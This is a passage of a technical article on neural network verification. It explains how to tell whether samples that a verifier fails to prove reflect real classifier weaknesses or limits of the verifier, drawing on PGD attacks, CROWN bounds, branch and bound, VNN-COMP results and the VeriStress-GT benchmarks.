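# Using verification failures to guide adversarial retraining: telling real model weaknesses from limits of the verifier

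## What does it mean when a verifier cannot verify a sample?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a trained model behaves correctly on every input in some set. Researchers have applied verifiers to image classifiers, networks that issue collision-avoidance advice to aircraft, and neural controllers. A proof can fail because the model misbehaves on some input in the set, or because the verifier is too coarse, too slow or too buggy to show that the model is correct. If there are failing inputs, retraining on them makes sense. Otherwise, the developer has to choose between improving the verifier, making the model easier to verify, and leaving the model alone.

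### The specification

Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign an input to one of K classes. Take a sample: an image x₀ with the correct label y. The model f turns any image x into K scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin at x is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score:

h(x) = min over i ≠ y of [ f_y(x) − f_i(x) ]

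A positive margin means a correct prediction. Around the sample lies a region of permitted changes, usually a ball of radius ε (epsilon), which contains every image whose pixel values all stay within ε of those in x₀. With ε = 8/255, a common choice for small colour images, each colour value may shift by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The property that the verifier tries to prove is the specification:

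h(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) states the problem in this form and describes it as the common setting for comparing verifiers. The problem is hard because the specification must hold for every input in the ball. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and no amount of sampling exhausts a ball in 3,072 dimensions. A single input in the ball with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample and makes the specification false. The counterexample is confirmed once somebody has run the real model on it and seen the violation.

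The same logic applies to specifications that describe other sets and other kinds of output. For a text classifier, the region might be a box that encloses the numerical representations of many rewordings of one sentence.

### What a verifier can return

A verifier typically covers the whole region at once by calculating a lower bound, a number that the margin cannot fall below anywhere in the region. If the bound is positive, the specification holds. If the bound is negative, the result is inconclusive. With a bound of −0.2, for example, the lowest true margin might be −0.1, which is a real error, or +0.3, in which case the specification holds but the bound is too loose to prove it. Verifiers can tighten a loose bound with more computation, but Zhou, Chavez and colleagues point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

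A verifier is sound if no counterexample exists whenever it reports a proof. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict, true or false, given enough time. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, claim that it is both sound and complete for networks built on ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces their description. With a limit of 100 seconds per sample, even a complete verifier can run out of time before reaching a verdict, so it can leave samples undecided just as an incomplete one does.

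In practice a run ends in one of five ways.

| Outcome | What it establishes | Status of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | No counterexample exists, provided the verifier is sound | Verified |
| Counterexample, confirmed on the real model | The specification is false | Unverified: falsified |
| "Unknown" | Nothing: the method finished without an answer | Unverified: undecided |
| Timeout | Nothing: the budget ran out | Unverified: undecided |
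| Unsupported model or crash | Nothing: the analysis may never have started | Unverified: undecided |

The last three outcomes can have quite mundane causes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, print the tool developers' own notes, which include several. SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs, returns "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 effective input dimensions, because its sampling scheme goes no higher. Agate, an early-stage verifier, could not process operations whose output shape depends on the input. An "unknown" from either tool on those grounds carries no information about the model. (Anyone who reads verifier logs should also know that the competition's file format describes the counterexample, so "sat" means that a counterexample exists and "unsat" means a proof.)

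An "unverified" sample can therefore be either falsified or undecided. It is falsified if there is a known input in the region on which the model errs. If neither a proof nor such an input has been found, the sample is undecided, and the model may be right everywhere in the region.

An undecided sample can also be decided later without any change to the model. The oldest well-known test problems, ACAS Xu, consist of 186 checks on 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The first verification attempts took between seconds and days per check, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per check, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47.

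### How an attack looks for counterexamples

An attack is a search for an input in the region that violates the specification. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the standard in a 2018 paper. It works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around x₀.
2. Run the model and calculate a loss L, a number that grows as the correct class loses ground to the others. Then calculate the gradient of L with respect to the input, which tells for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
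3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Clip any value that has left the ball back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Check the margin. If it is zero or less, stop with a counterexample. Otherwise go back to step 2, and after a fixed number of steps start again from a new random point.

Steps 2 to 4 make one line of mathematics, in which Π stands for the projection:

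x_(t+1) = Π[ x_t + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(x_t), y) ) ]

If PGD finds an input that the real model gets wrong, the weakness is real. If it finds nothing, the search may have stopped at a local maximum of the loss and missed a higher one elsewhere in the ball. Zhou and colleagues note that attacks usually fall short of the global optimum. More steps and restarts help but require more computation. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the designers of one competition benchmark ran PGD for 100 steps with 1,000 restarts to remove samples with findable counterexamples. A sample that survives such a search is probably robust, but its robustness remains unproven.

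The same search sits inside adversarial training, the standard method for making a model robust. Its objective is a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

The inner maximization looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the model's loss on a given sample. The outer minimization adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize the average of these worst losses over the training data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so PGD approximates the solution, and the model trains only against the perturbations PGD finds. A verifier computes upper bounds on the same maximum. Training on those bounds instead is called certified training, and it tends to produce models that are easier to verify.

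### Attack and proof as a bracket

Attacks and verifiers are useful together because an attack can miss counterexamples that exist, while a sound verifier can fail to prove a specification that holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test samples correctly. (For the other 50, the unaltered image is already a counterexample.) PGD finds counterexamples for 210 of the 950, and a sound verifier proves the specification for 620 of the remaining 740.

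Certified accuracy, the share of test samples that the model classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves the specification, is 62%. True robust accuracy, the share on which the specification holds, is between 62% and 74%. The upper bound is 74% because 260 samples have known counterexamples, and the 120 undecided samples account for the difference between the bounds. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound and a better verifier can raise the lower bound without any change to the model.

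Real brackets can be about as wide. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a recent form of certified training and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. Ladner and colleagues report the accuracies and timeouts, from which the last two columns below are calculated. The upper limit is certified accuracy plus timeouts, and the undecided share is timeouts as a fraction of all correctly classified samples that lack a proof.

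| Dataset, ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit | Undecided share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% | 6% |
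| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% | 18% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% | 30% |

Although the verification run used about 35 days of machine time on its 2,994 timeouts alone, it does not show which of the two networks in the first two rows is more robust. The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher, but its true robust accuracy lies somewhere between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wide network's lies somewhere between 60.28% and 74.61%.

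The last column bears more directly on retraining. At the larger radius of 8/255, a correctly classified sample without a proof nearly always has a counterexample. For the wide network at 2/255, more than half of such samples are undecided. Treating every unverified sample as a weakness would therefore be roughly right at 8/255, but most of the samples it flagged for the wide network would have no known counterexample. All six models were trained with methods meant to make proofs easier, so the brackets would probably be wider for ordinary networks.

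### Why training needs the distinction

A falsified sample gives the developer an input the model gets wrong and the label it should have given. The developer can use these to correct the model's behaviour on that input and, with luck, near it. An undecided sample provides no such input, so the developer can either look for a better proof, by allowing more time or using tighter bounds, or alter the model to make the proof easier. Altering the model may mean changing one whose predictions in that region were already right.

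In the invented example, 330 correctly classified samples lack a proof. Of these, 210 reveal real faults, which would go uncorrected if a developer blamed the verifier for all 330. The other 120 have no confirmed fault to correct, even if the developer treats them as weaknesses.

The distinction also affects how to interpret a rise in certified accuracy. If certified accuracy on 1,000 samples rises from 62% to 70% after retraining, the model may have stopped making errors on 80 samples, or it may be making the same predictions as before in a form that the verifier handles better. Relusplitter, a competition benchmark built by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, demonstrates the second effect in reverse. It rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but the same specification is harder to prove. Certified accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the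 verifier, and a developer who wants to assess the model also has to track the number of falsified samples.

### How much current verifiers decide

The best public evidence on this comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers. An instance there consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof earns 10 points and so does a correct counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150 points, and a timeout, an error or an "unknown" earns nothing. With these numbers one mistake cancels fifteen correct answers, so a tool in doubt does better to return "unknown". When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that reports a violation: it must hand over the input, and the organisers run the network on it. (For 2026 they tightened the check, because rounding differences between machines had made some borderline counterexamples hard to judge.)

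The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 instances in the regular track, which uses benchmarks that at least half of the teams voted for. It proved 1,493 and falsified 1,082. Kaulen and colleagues give no total, but their percentages for the 16 benchmarks imply 2,699 instances, so the winner settled about 95% and left 124 open. All 124 are image classification instances: 71 on CIFAR-100, 27 on a benchmark of fully connected classifiers, 25 on TinyImageNet, and 1 on a set of indoor scenes.

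The 2026 track was larger, with 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. The same verifier won again and settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It got one wrong and left 208 open. The teams had voted eight more benchmarks into the regular track, some of them difficult by design, so the slightly lower percentage doesn't indicate that the verifier got worse. The largest group of open instances, 77, comes from a vision transformer benchmark whose designers had filtered out samples that PGD could break or simple bounds could prove.

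These percentages make verifiers look somewhat better than they are. Nearly a third of the instances in 2026 (1,080) come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units, and the winner settled all of them. Without that benchmark, the winner's rate falls to 91%. It is 63% on the 60 instances that Kaulen drew from the six networks in the table above, deliberately favouring slow ones.

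The number of undecided samples also depends heavily on the verifier. Kaulen entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, as a baseline. It runs PGD, then tries two quick bounding methods, and returns "unknown" if they fail. Over the whole regular track it found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, about 27% as many. Part of that shortfall comes from eight benchmarks on which it decided no instances, so CIFAR-100 is a cleaner comparison. Of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, SuperSimple falsified 33 and proved none, while the winner falsified 33, proved 127 and left 40 undecided. A developer with only SuperSimple would have had 167 undecided samples, and on at least 127 of them the model had no fault to correct.

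## Why does a verifier fail on a sample that the model handles correctly?

α,β-CROWN proved so much more than SuperSimple on the same networks because it can bound the margin more closely from below. There are four main ways to calculate such a bound, in rising order of cost: interval arithmetic, linear relaxation, linear relaxation with optimised slopes, and branch and bound. A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how each works, and why the first three can fail on a model that makes no mistakes.

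### A network small enough to check by hand

Let the input x range over [−1, 1], and let the margin be

h(x) = c + ReLU(x + 0.2) − ReLU(x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

For x below −0.2, both units output zero and the margin is c. Between −0.2 and 0, only the first unit is active, and the margin rises to c + 0.2, where it stays for x above 0. The lowest margin is therefore c, so the specification holds when c = 0.2 but is false when c = −0.1, with x = −1 as a counterexample.

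For a ReLU unit with input z, a verifier establishes bounds l ≤ z ≤ u that hold throughout the region. If l ≥ 0, the unit passes z through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. In both cases the unit is stable, meaning that it is linear over the whole region, so a verifier can treat it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable. In the example, z lies in [−0.8, 1.2] for the first unit and in [−1, 1] for the second, so both are unstable.

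### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic carries a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit through the network, layer by layer. For a weighted sum z = b + Σ wⱼaⱼ, where each aⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the lowest value is

l = b + Σ (over wⱼ > 0) wⱼlⱼ + Σ (over wⱼ < 0) wⱼuⱼ

The highest value follows by swapping lⱼ and uⱼ. A ReLU then turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example, the first unit's output lies in [0, 1.2] and the second's in [0, 1], so the margin is at least c + 0 − 1. With c = 0.2, this bound is −0.8, while the true minimum is 0.2. The bound combines the first unit's output at x = −1 with the second unit's output at x = 1, and no single input produces both. This happens because the intervals bound each unit separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x.

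### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps that record by enclosing each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and every slope α from 0 to 1 is safe, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. CROWN picks the slope separately for each unit to keep the line close to the ReLU, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. For the first unit in the example, the area between the line and the graph is 0.32 with slope 1 and 0.72 with slope 0, so CROWN picks slope 1.

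CROWN works backwards from the margin, replacing each unit's output with its lower line where the output's coefficient is positive and its upper line where the coefficient is negative. Repeating this down to the input leaves one linear function, a·x + b, that lies below the margin everywhere in the region. Its minimum over a ball of radius ε around x₀ is a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

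For the example, with x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, the substitution gives

h(x) ≥ c + α(x + 0.2) − 0.5(x + 1) = (α − 0.5)x + c − 0.5 + 0.2α

and so the lower bound is c − 0.5 + 0.2α − |α − 0.5|. With c = 0.2 and slope 1 it comes to −0.6.

α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and raises the bound by gradient ascent. It can stop at any moment, since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. Here the best slope is 0.5, at which the terms in x cancel and the bound rises to −0.2. The rule that kept the first unit's line close to its graph had missed this slope because it looked at one unit alone, while the best slope for the margin also depends on the second.

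### Branch and bound

No slope does better than −0.2. To go further, a verifier can split the problem at the point where an unstable unit switches on. For the second unit that is x = 0:

- On [−1, 0] the second unit outputs zero. The first is still unstable, but with slope 0 its lower line is zero, so the bound is c = 0.2.
- On [0, 1] both units are active, and the margin is exactly c + (x + 0.2) − x = 0.4.

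Both bounds are positive, which proves the specification.

| Method | Lower bound | c = 0.2 (specification true) | c = −0.1 (specification false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | c − 1 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| CROWN, slope 1 | c − 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| α-CROWN, slope 0.5 | c − 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Branch and bound, one split | c | 0.2 | −0.1 |

With c = −0.1, every method correctly fails to prove the specification, because the model violates it. The size of a negative bound doesn't reliably show whether a model is faulty, since CROWN's bound of −0.6 for the correct model is lower than α-CROWN's −0.5 for the faulty one. The second column also shows that α-CROWN proves the specification only when c exceeds 0.4, so it leaves every model of this kind with a true lowest margin between 0 and 0.4 undecided, even though these models are robust.

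*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes the general branch-and-bound loop in three replaceable parts: a rule for selecting a piece of the problem, a method for bounding it, and a rule for splitting it if the bound is inconclusive. Once every unstable unit on a branch has a fixed state, the network there is linear and the bound can be exact, which makes the method complete for ReLU networks. β-CROWN, part of the competition-winning verifier α,β-CROWN, includes the conditions set by earlier splits in the bounds.

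Splitting can make up for a crude bounding method, but it takes more pieces. With intervals instead of linear bounds, the left half of the example passes at once, but the right half gets a bound of −0.6. Cutting the right half in two raises the bound to −0.1 for each piece, and cutting it in four raises it to 0.15. The proof then takes five pieces, where CROWN needed two. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) reports the same trade-off on small networks such as those of ACAS Xu, where the verifier could compute the tightest bounds for every unit and the gains were often significant.

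### How the looseness builds up

Errors in a verifier's bounds for early layers carry into later ones, and interval arithmetic is affected most. Suppose each layer is linear, with no ReLU, and replaces a pair of values (a, b) with ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). Two such layers return the original pair, so after ten layers both values have the same ranges as at the start. Interval arithmetic widens each range by a factor of √2 per layer, so its ranges after ten layers are 32 times too wide. CROWN makes no error on these layers because they have no ReLU to relax.

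Unstable units also add error to CROWN's bounds. The upper line is farthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). This gap is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] and 1 for [−2, 2]. The values l and u are themselves bounds that the verifier computed by relaxing earlier layers. A loose bound in an early layer therefore widens the triangles in later layers and can make a stable unit look unstable.

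Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how much the bounds on individual units affect solving time. Their verifier gives each unstable unit a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, then passes the whole system to an exact solver. On one convolutional network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the solver took 0.08 seconds per sample on average and explored about two nodes of its search tree. When they computed the unit bounds as if the input could be any image, instead of one inside the small ball, the same problem took 56 seconds and about 650 nodes.

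### The limit on relaxing neurons one at a time

If a verifier lets the 0-or-1 variable in Tjeng and colleagues' encoding take any value in between, each ReLU is relaxed to a triangle, bounded below by both 0 and z and above by the upper line. No smaller convex shape contains the graph of a single ReLU. In the example, no algorithm can use these triangles to prove a better lower bound on the margin than the −0.2 that α-CROWN had already reached. At x = −0.2, the triangles allow the first unit to output 0 and the second 0.4, which gives a margin of 0.2 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.2. That point is a spurious counterexample, because the real second unit outputs 0 there and the real margin is 0.2.

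Salman and colleagues proved that this obstacle limits a whole family of verifiers. Although these verifiers were published under different names and seem to use different mathematics, none can produce a tighter bound than the best one available from relaxing each unit separately. They then used more than 22 years of processor time to compute that best bound for real networks, and compared it with the results of the exact method, which was limited to an hour per problem. The table gives four of their results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, trained on MNIST. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives a lower bound on the share of test images that are provably robust but that no verifier in the family can verify.

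| Training and ε | Known errors | Not proved by the exact method | Not proved by the best separate relaxation | Robust but out of reach, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 17.03% |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.18% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 4.26% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 27.22% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 2.79% |

In the third row, treating every failed relaxation as a model weakness would wrongly flag more than a quarter of all test images. In the last row, the figure is under 3% because the training method used a relaxation of this kind.

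Some methods escape the limit by relaxing several operations or values jointly. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, which gives a smaller shape when the sum has many terms. With a single input, as in the example, this is the same as relaxing them separately. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, add constraints on the products of selected pairs of values, so the relaxation keeps part of the dependence between them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, their method certified more samples than separate relaxation and was competitive with α,β-CROWN. It is still incomplete, so it can leave a robust input uncertified, which the paper counts as a false negative.

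### Why the search can run out of time

Branch and bound has no such limit, but it can need a great many branches, because U unstable units have up to 2ᵁ combinations of on and off. Twenty units give about a million combinations, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. *Clip-and-Verify* notes that this is the worst-case cost of any exact verifier that works by fixing units on or off, and that stabilising one unit halves it. Approximation doesn't avoid the difficulty in general, since even estimating the largest safe radius to within a constant factor is NP-hard, according to the online guide *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*.

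Verification is usually easier than the worst case. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because most of the units were stable over the small balls they checked. Salman and colleagues mention that Reluplex, an older exact verifier, could take several hours to verify one input to a network with 300 neurons. The difficulty depends on how many units remain unstable and how many of those a verifier has to split before the bounds turn positive.

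Recent work tries to shorten the search. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives extra constraints from branches that the verifier has already closed and uses them to tighten the bounds on the remaining branches. The method in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) first visits the branches most likely to contain a counterexample. A better order helps mostly on samples that have a counterexample, since a proof has to close every branch regardless of order.

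### Networks that are robust by construction

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built networks whose robustness follows from a short mathematical argument, so a timeout or other failure on them is due to the verifier and not to a weakness in the network. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, has nine constructions, which they used to make 225 instances.

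Two of the constructions exploit lost dependence. The paired-bias networks are a large version of the two-unit example: they average many differences of the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + b′), with b > b′, and add a positive constant. Each difference is at least zero whatever s is, but a verifier that relaxes the two terms separately can arrive at a negative bound. The other construction, "mutually exclusive activation patterns" (MEAP), uses pairs of units with inputs

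z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀)

The two values in each pair always add up to 2γ, so the larger is at least γ. The correct class's score is the smallest of these larger values across all pairs, and the other scores are zero, so the margin is at least γ everywhere. Each unit on its own is unstable whenever γ < ε‖w‖₁, and a relaxation that treats the units separately allows both units in a pair to output zero, which is impossible in the actual network.

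The input-corner networks give the correct class a constant score and the other classes scores that are convex functions of the input. A convex function on a box is highest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to tell whether another class can outscore the correct one. A verifier that doesn't use this fact has to account for up to 4,096 ReLUs that switch between active and inactive at the sample.

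Two constructions test the effect of size and depth. In one, the first layer maps the entire region to a single point, so all the layers that follow (up to 50 in the study) receive a constant. In the other, every convolutional layer shrinks perturbations by a factor λ < 1, and the margin at the sample is larger than any change that can reach the output.

For small ordinary networks, the exact-radius construction computes the distance r* from the sample to its nearest counterexample and sets ε to between 0.5 and 0.99999 of that distance. For polynomial networks, which replace ReLU with a power function, the construction picks a point on the decision boundary and places the sample at distance ε + δ from it, so the point lies δ outside the region to be verified. Another part of the boundary might still enter the region, and Troxell and colleagues rule that out only by a numerical search from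 50 starting points. The labels of these 22 instances are therefore less certain than the rest.

The last two constructions use attention, the mechanism by which language models weigh the parts of a sequence against each other. One guarantees that the highest-weighted part stays the same under every permitted change. The other gives one part so much of the weight that the output stays near that part's value. Both also require a margin larger than the remaining drift.

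Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers with a limit of 600 seconds per instance (360 for the polynomial networks). The upper part of the table shows the number of proofs.

| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEAP | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Input corners | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
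| Constant on the region | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Deep contractive | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Polynomial | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed-order attention | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Dominant-key attention | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All proofs** | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 | 122 | 102 |
| False counterexamples | | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
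| Timeout or unknown | | 32 | 23 | 25 | 41 | 45 |
| Error or unsupported | | 0 | 12 | 40 | 57 | 77 |

(The totals don't quite match the paper's own breakdown, which gives nnenum 105 proofs and records timeouts for PyRAT on the polynomial networks, where the totals seem to count errors.)

Even the best verifier, α,β-CROWN, left 32 of the 225 instances (14%) undecided. It would probably have done better on its usual hardware, because it relies on GPUs for speed and the experiments ran on CPUs. Size and depth alone caused little trouble, since all five tools proved all 50 contractive networks. Small networks close to their exact radius were much harder. NeuralSAT proved 27 of them and α,β-CROWN only 19, so NeuralSAT proved at least eight that α,β-CROWN did not. Verifiers can also fail by returning a wrong answer, as with the false counterexamples, many of which stem from rounding tolerances,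 and a software bug that the project uncovered.

A separate test varied the polynomial networks one setting at a time, with five samples per setting and a limit of 300 seconds. α,β-CROWN proved all five samples at degrees up to 16, but only two at degree 22. At degree 10, it proved all five at a gap of 0.005 and one at a gap of 0.0001. Raising the number of inputs from 50 to 300, or the width from 50 to 500, made no difference. Successful proofs took six to ten seconds on average even in the hard settings, so a run that had not finished after half a minute usually did not finish within the limit.

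### The Difficulty Profile

Troxell and colleagues calculate five numbers to describe why an instance is hard, and call them its Difficulty Profile. The calculations use the interval bound and a set of inputs sampled from the region, and don't require running a full verifier. The last column below shows the five numbers for the two-unit example with c = 0.2, assuming evenly spread samples and leaving out the small constants that prevent division by zero.

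| Component | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin, M | Lowest margin among the sampled inputs | 0.2 |
| Relative interval gap, G | (M − interval lower bound) / \|M\| | 5 |
| Unstable fraction, U | Share of units that are unstable under interval bounds | 1 |
| Local-region complexity, A | Logarithm of the number of distinct (rounded) gradients of the margin among the samples | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
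| Effective gradient dimension, d | Average of ‖g‖₁² / ‖g‖₂², where g is the gradient of the margin | about 0.1 |

The last component estimates how many input values the margin depends on at once. It equals 1 if a single pixel value matters and r if r of them matter equally. (In the example it is below 1 because the margin is flat over nine tenths of the region.)

The components associated with timeouts differed across sets of instances. G, U and d all became large as the MEAP instances got harder. On the input-corner instances, where A = 0 and d is close to 0, the verifiers slowed down or timed out as G grew. Troxell and colleagues also profiled two older benchmarks. In one, made up of fully connected MNIST networks, the last 16 instances have a G of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the others, and the researchers consider loose bounds the main obstacle there. In the other,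 made up of convolutional networks, seven instances could be proved by at most two of the five verifiers, and all seven have d above 1,000. The components also interact, since the unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when d was small.

The profile gives plausible explanations, but the study did not test whether changing any single component would prevent a timeout on those older benchmarks. G also depends on both the looseness of the relaxation and the size of the margin, because it divides by the margin. In the two-unit example, the interval bound is always 1 below the true minimum, so G is 5 when c = 0.2 and 100 when c = 0.01, although the relaxation is equally loose in both cases. A very large G can therefore occur just because a sample is close to the decision boundary.

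### Signs of trouble on an ordinary sample

Most verifiers already compute numbers that indicate how a run is going. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, used them to predict timeouts. Some are available before the search begins:

- the margin at the unaltered sample
- the first lower bound, and the improved one after the slopes have been optimised
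- the lowest margin that an attack reached
- the number of unstable units

Others change during the search, such as the number of branches, the share already proved, the depth of the tree, the current overall bound and the time per batch of branches. A tree that keeps growing while the bound barely changes is a bad sign.

Kaulen, König and Hoos tested α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval on up to 11 benchmarks each, with a limit of 600 seconds per instance. Every 10 seconds, a random forest (a vote among 200 decision trees) predicted whether the run would finish in time, and stopped it if it predicted a timeout with at least 99% confidence. The forest predicted only running time, not whether a run would end in a proof or a counterexample.

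On average, the method identified 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that would have finished, counting only runs that lasted more than 10 seconds. It cut total running time by 64%. With α,β-CROWN, it lost 17 of 5,785 solved instances, 10 of them on one benchmark.

Some results were much worse than the averages. With α,β-CROWN, the method caught at least 94% of the timeouts on ten of the benchmarks but only 43% on the other, a large convolutional network for MNIST. With Oval, it caught 9% on a smaller network of the same type. Both networks produced few timeouts for the method to learn from. On a benchmark where VeriNet solved few instances after the first 10 seconds, the method wrongly predicted a timeout for 53% of the runs that would have finished. The forests learned from earlier runs on the same benchmark with the same verifier, so a developer with a new model would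 first have to let several hundred samples run to the end.

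## How can one find out whether an unverified sample hides a real counterexample?

Predicting that a run will time out saves computation, but it leaves open whether the sample is robust. To settle that, a developer has to work from both sides, with attacks that might find a counterexample and tighter bounds that might rule one out. Modern verifiers combine the two in various ways. Arranged roughly by cost, their steps make up the following procedure:

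1. Run the model on the unaltered sample. If the model gets it wrong, the sample is falsified.
2. Compute a quick lower bound on the margin, for instance with CROWN. If the bound is positive, the sample is verified.
3. If the bound is negative, take the input at which it is lowest and run the real model on that input. If the model errs, the sample is falsified. If not, this candidate was spurious, and the rest of the region remains open.
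4. Attack the model with several methods, each from many starting points. One success falsifies the sample. Failure proves nothing.
5. Tighten the bounds, by optimising the slopes or relaxing several units jointly. A positive bound verifies the sample.
6. Run branch and bound, and repeat step 3 on every branch that stays open. The sample is verified once all branches have positive bounds, and falsified as soon as the real model errs on a candidate.
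7. If the network is small enough, pass the problem to an exact solver. With enough time it returns a proof or a counterexample.
8. If the budget runs out first, record the sample as undecided, together with the best lower bound and the lowest margin that any search has found.

A candidate is a confirmed counterexample only if it lies inside the region, is a valid input (for example, with no pixel values outside the allowed range) and makes the real model violate the specification. Confirmation does not show that the specification is sensible.

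The attacks come early partly because a counterexample is easy to check. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has a counterexample in a region is NP-complete, and that showing there is none is coNP-complete. Both are hard in general, but anyone can check a counterexample by running the model once, while a proof of robustness may be a tree with many thousands of branches.

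### Running the model on the verifier's own candidate

Every failed linear bound supplies a candidate at almost no cost. Over a ball of radius ε, CROWN's linear bound a·x + b is lowest at

x* = x₀ − ε · sign(a)

Each pixel value moves by the full ε, down if its coefficient is positive and up if its coefficient is negative. This resembles one long PGD step, except that the direction comes from a relaxation of the whole region instead of the gradient at one point.

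In the two-unit network from the previous section, the model is faulty when c = −0.1. With slope 1, the linear bound is 0.5x − 0.4, which is lowest at x = −1. The real margin there is −0.1, so running the model once at that input falsifies the sample. With slope 0, the bound is −0.5x − 0.6, which is lowest at x = 1, where the real margin is 0.1. This candidate is spurious even though the model has a fault elsewhere in the region, so a spurious candidate shows only that the model is correct at that one input.

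Two verification set-ups built on the OVAL framework search for counterexamples differently. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), the verifier runs the network on the points where the lower bound is attained. In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the verifier repeatedly runs a momentum-based gradient attack on each sample, with a variety of settings. A developer can do both, since the candidates take so little compute.

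### Attacking from many starting points

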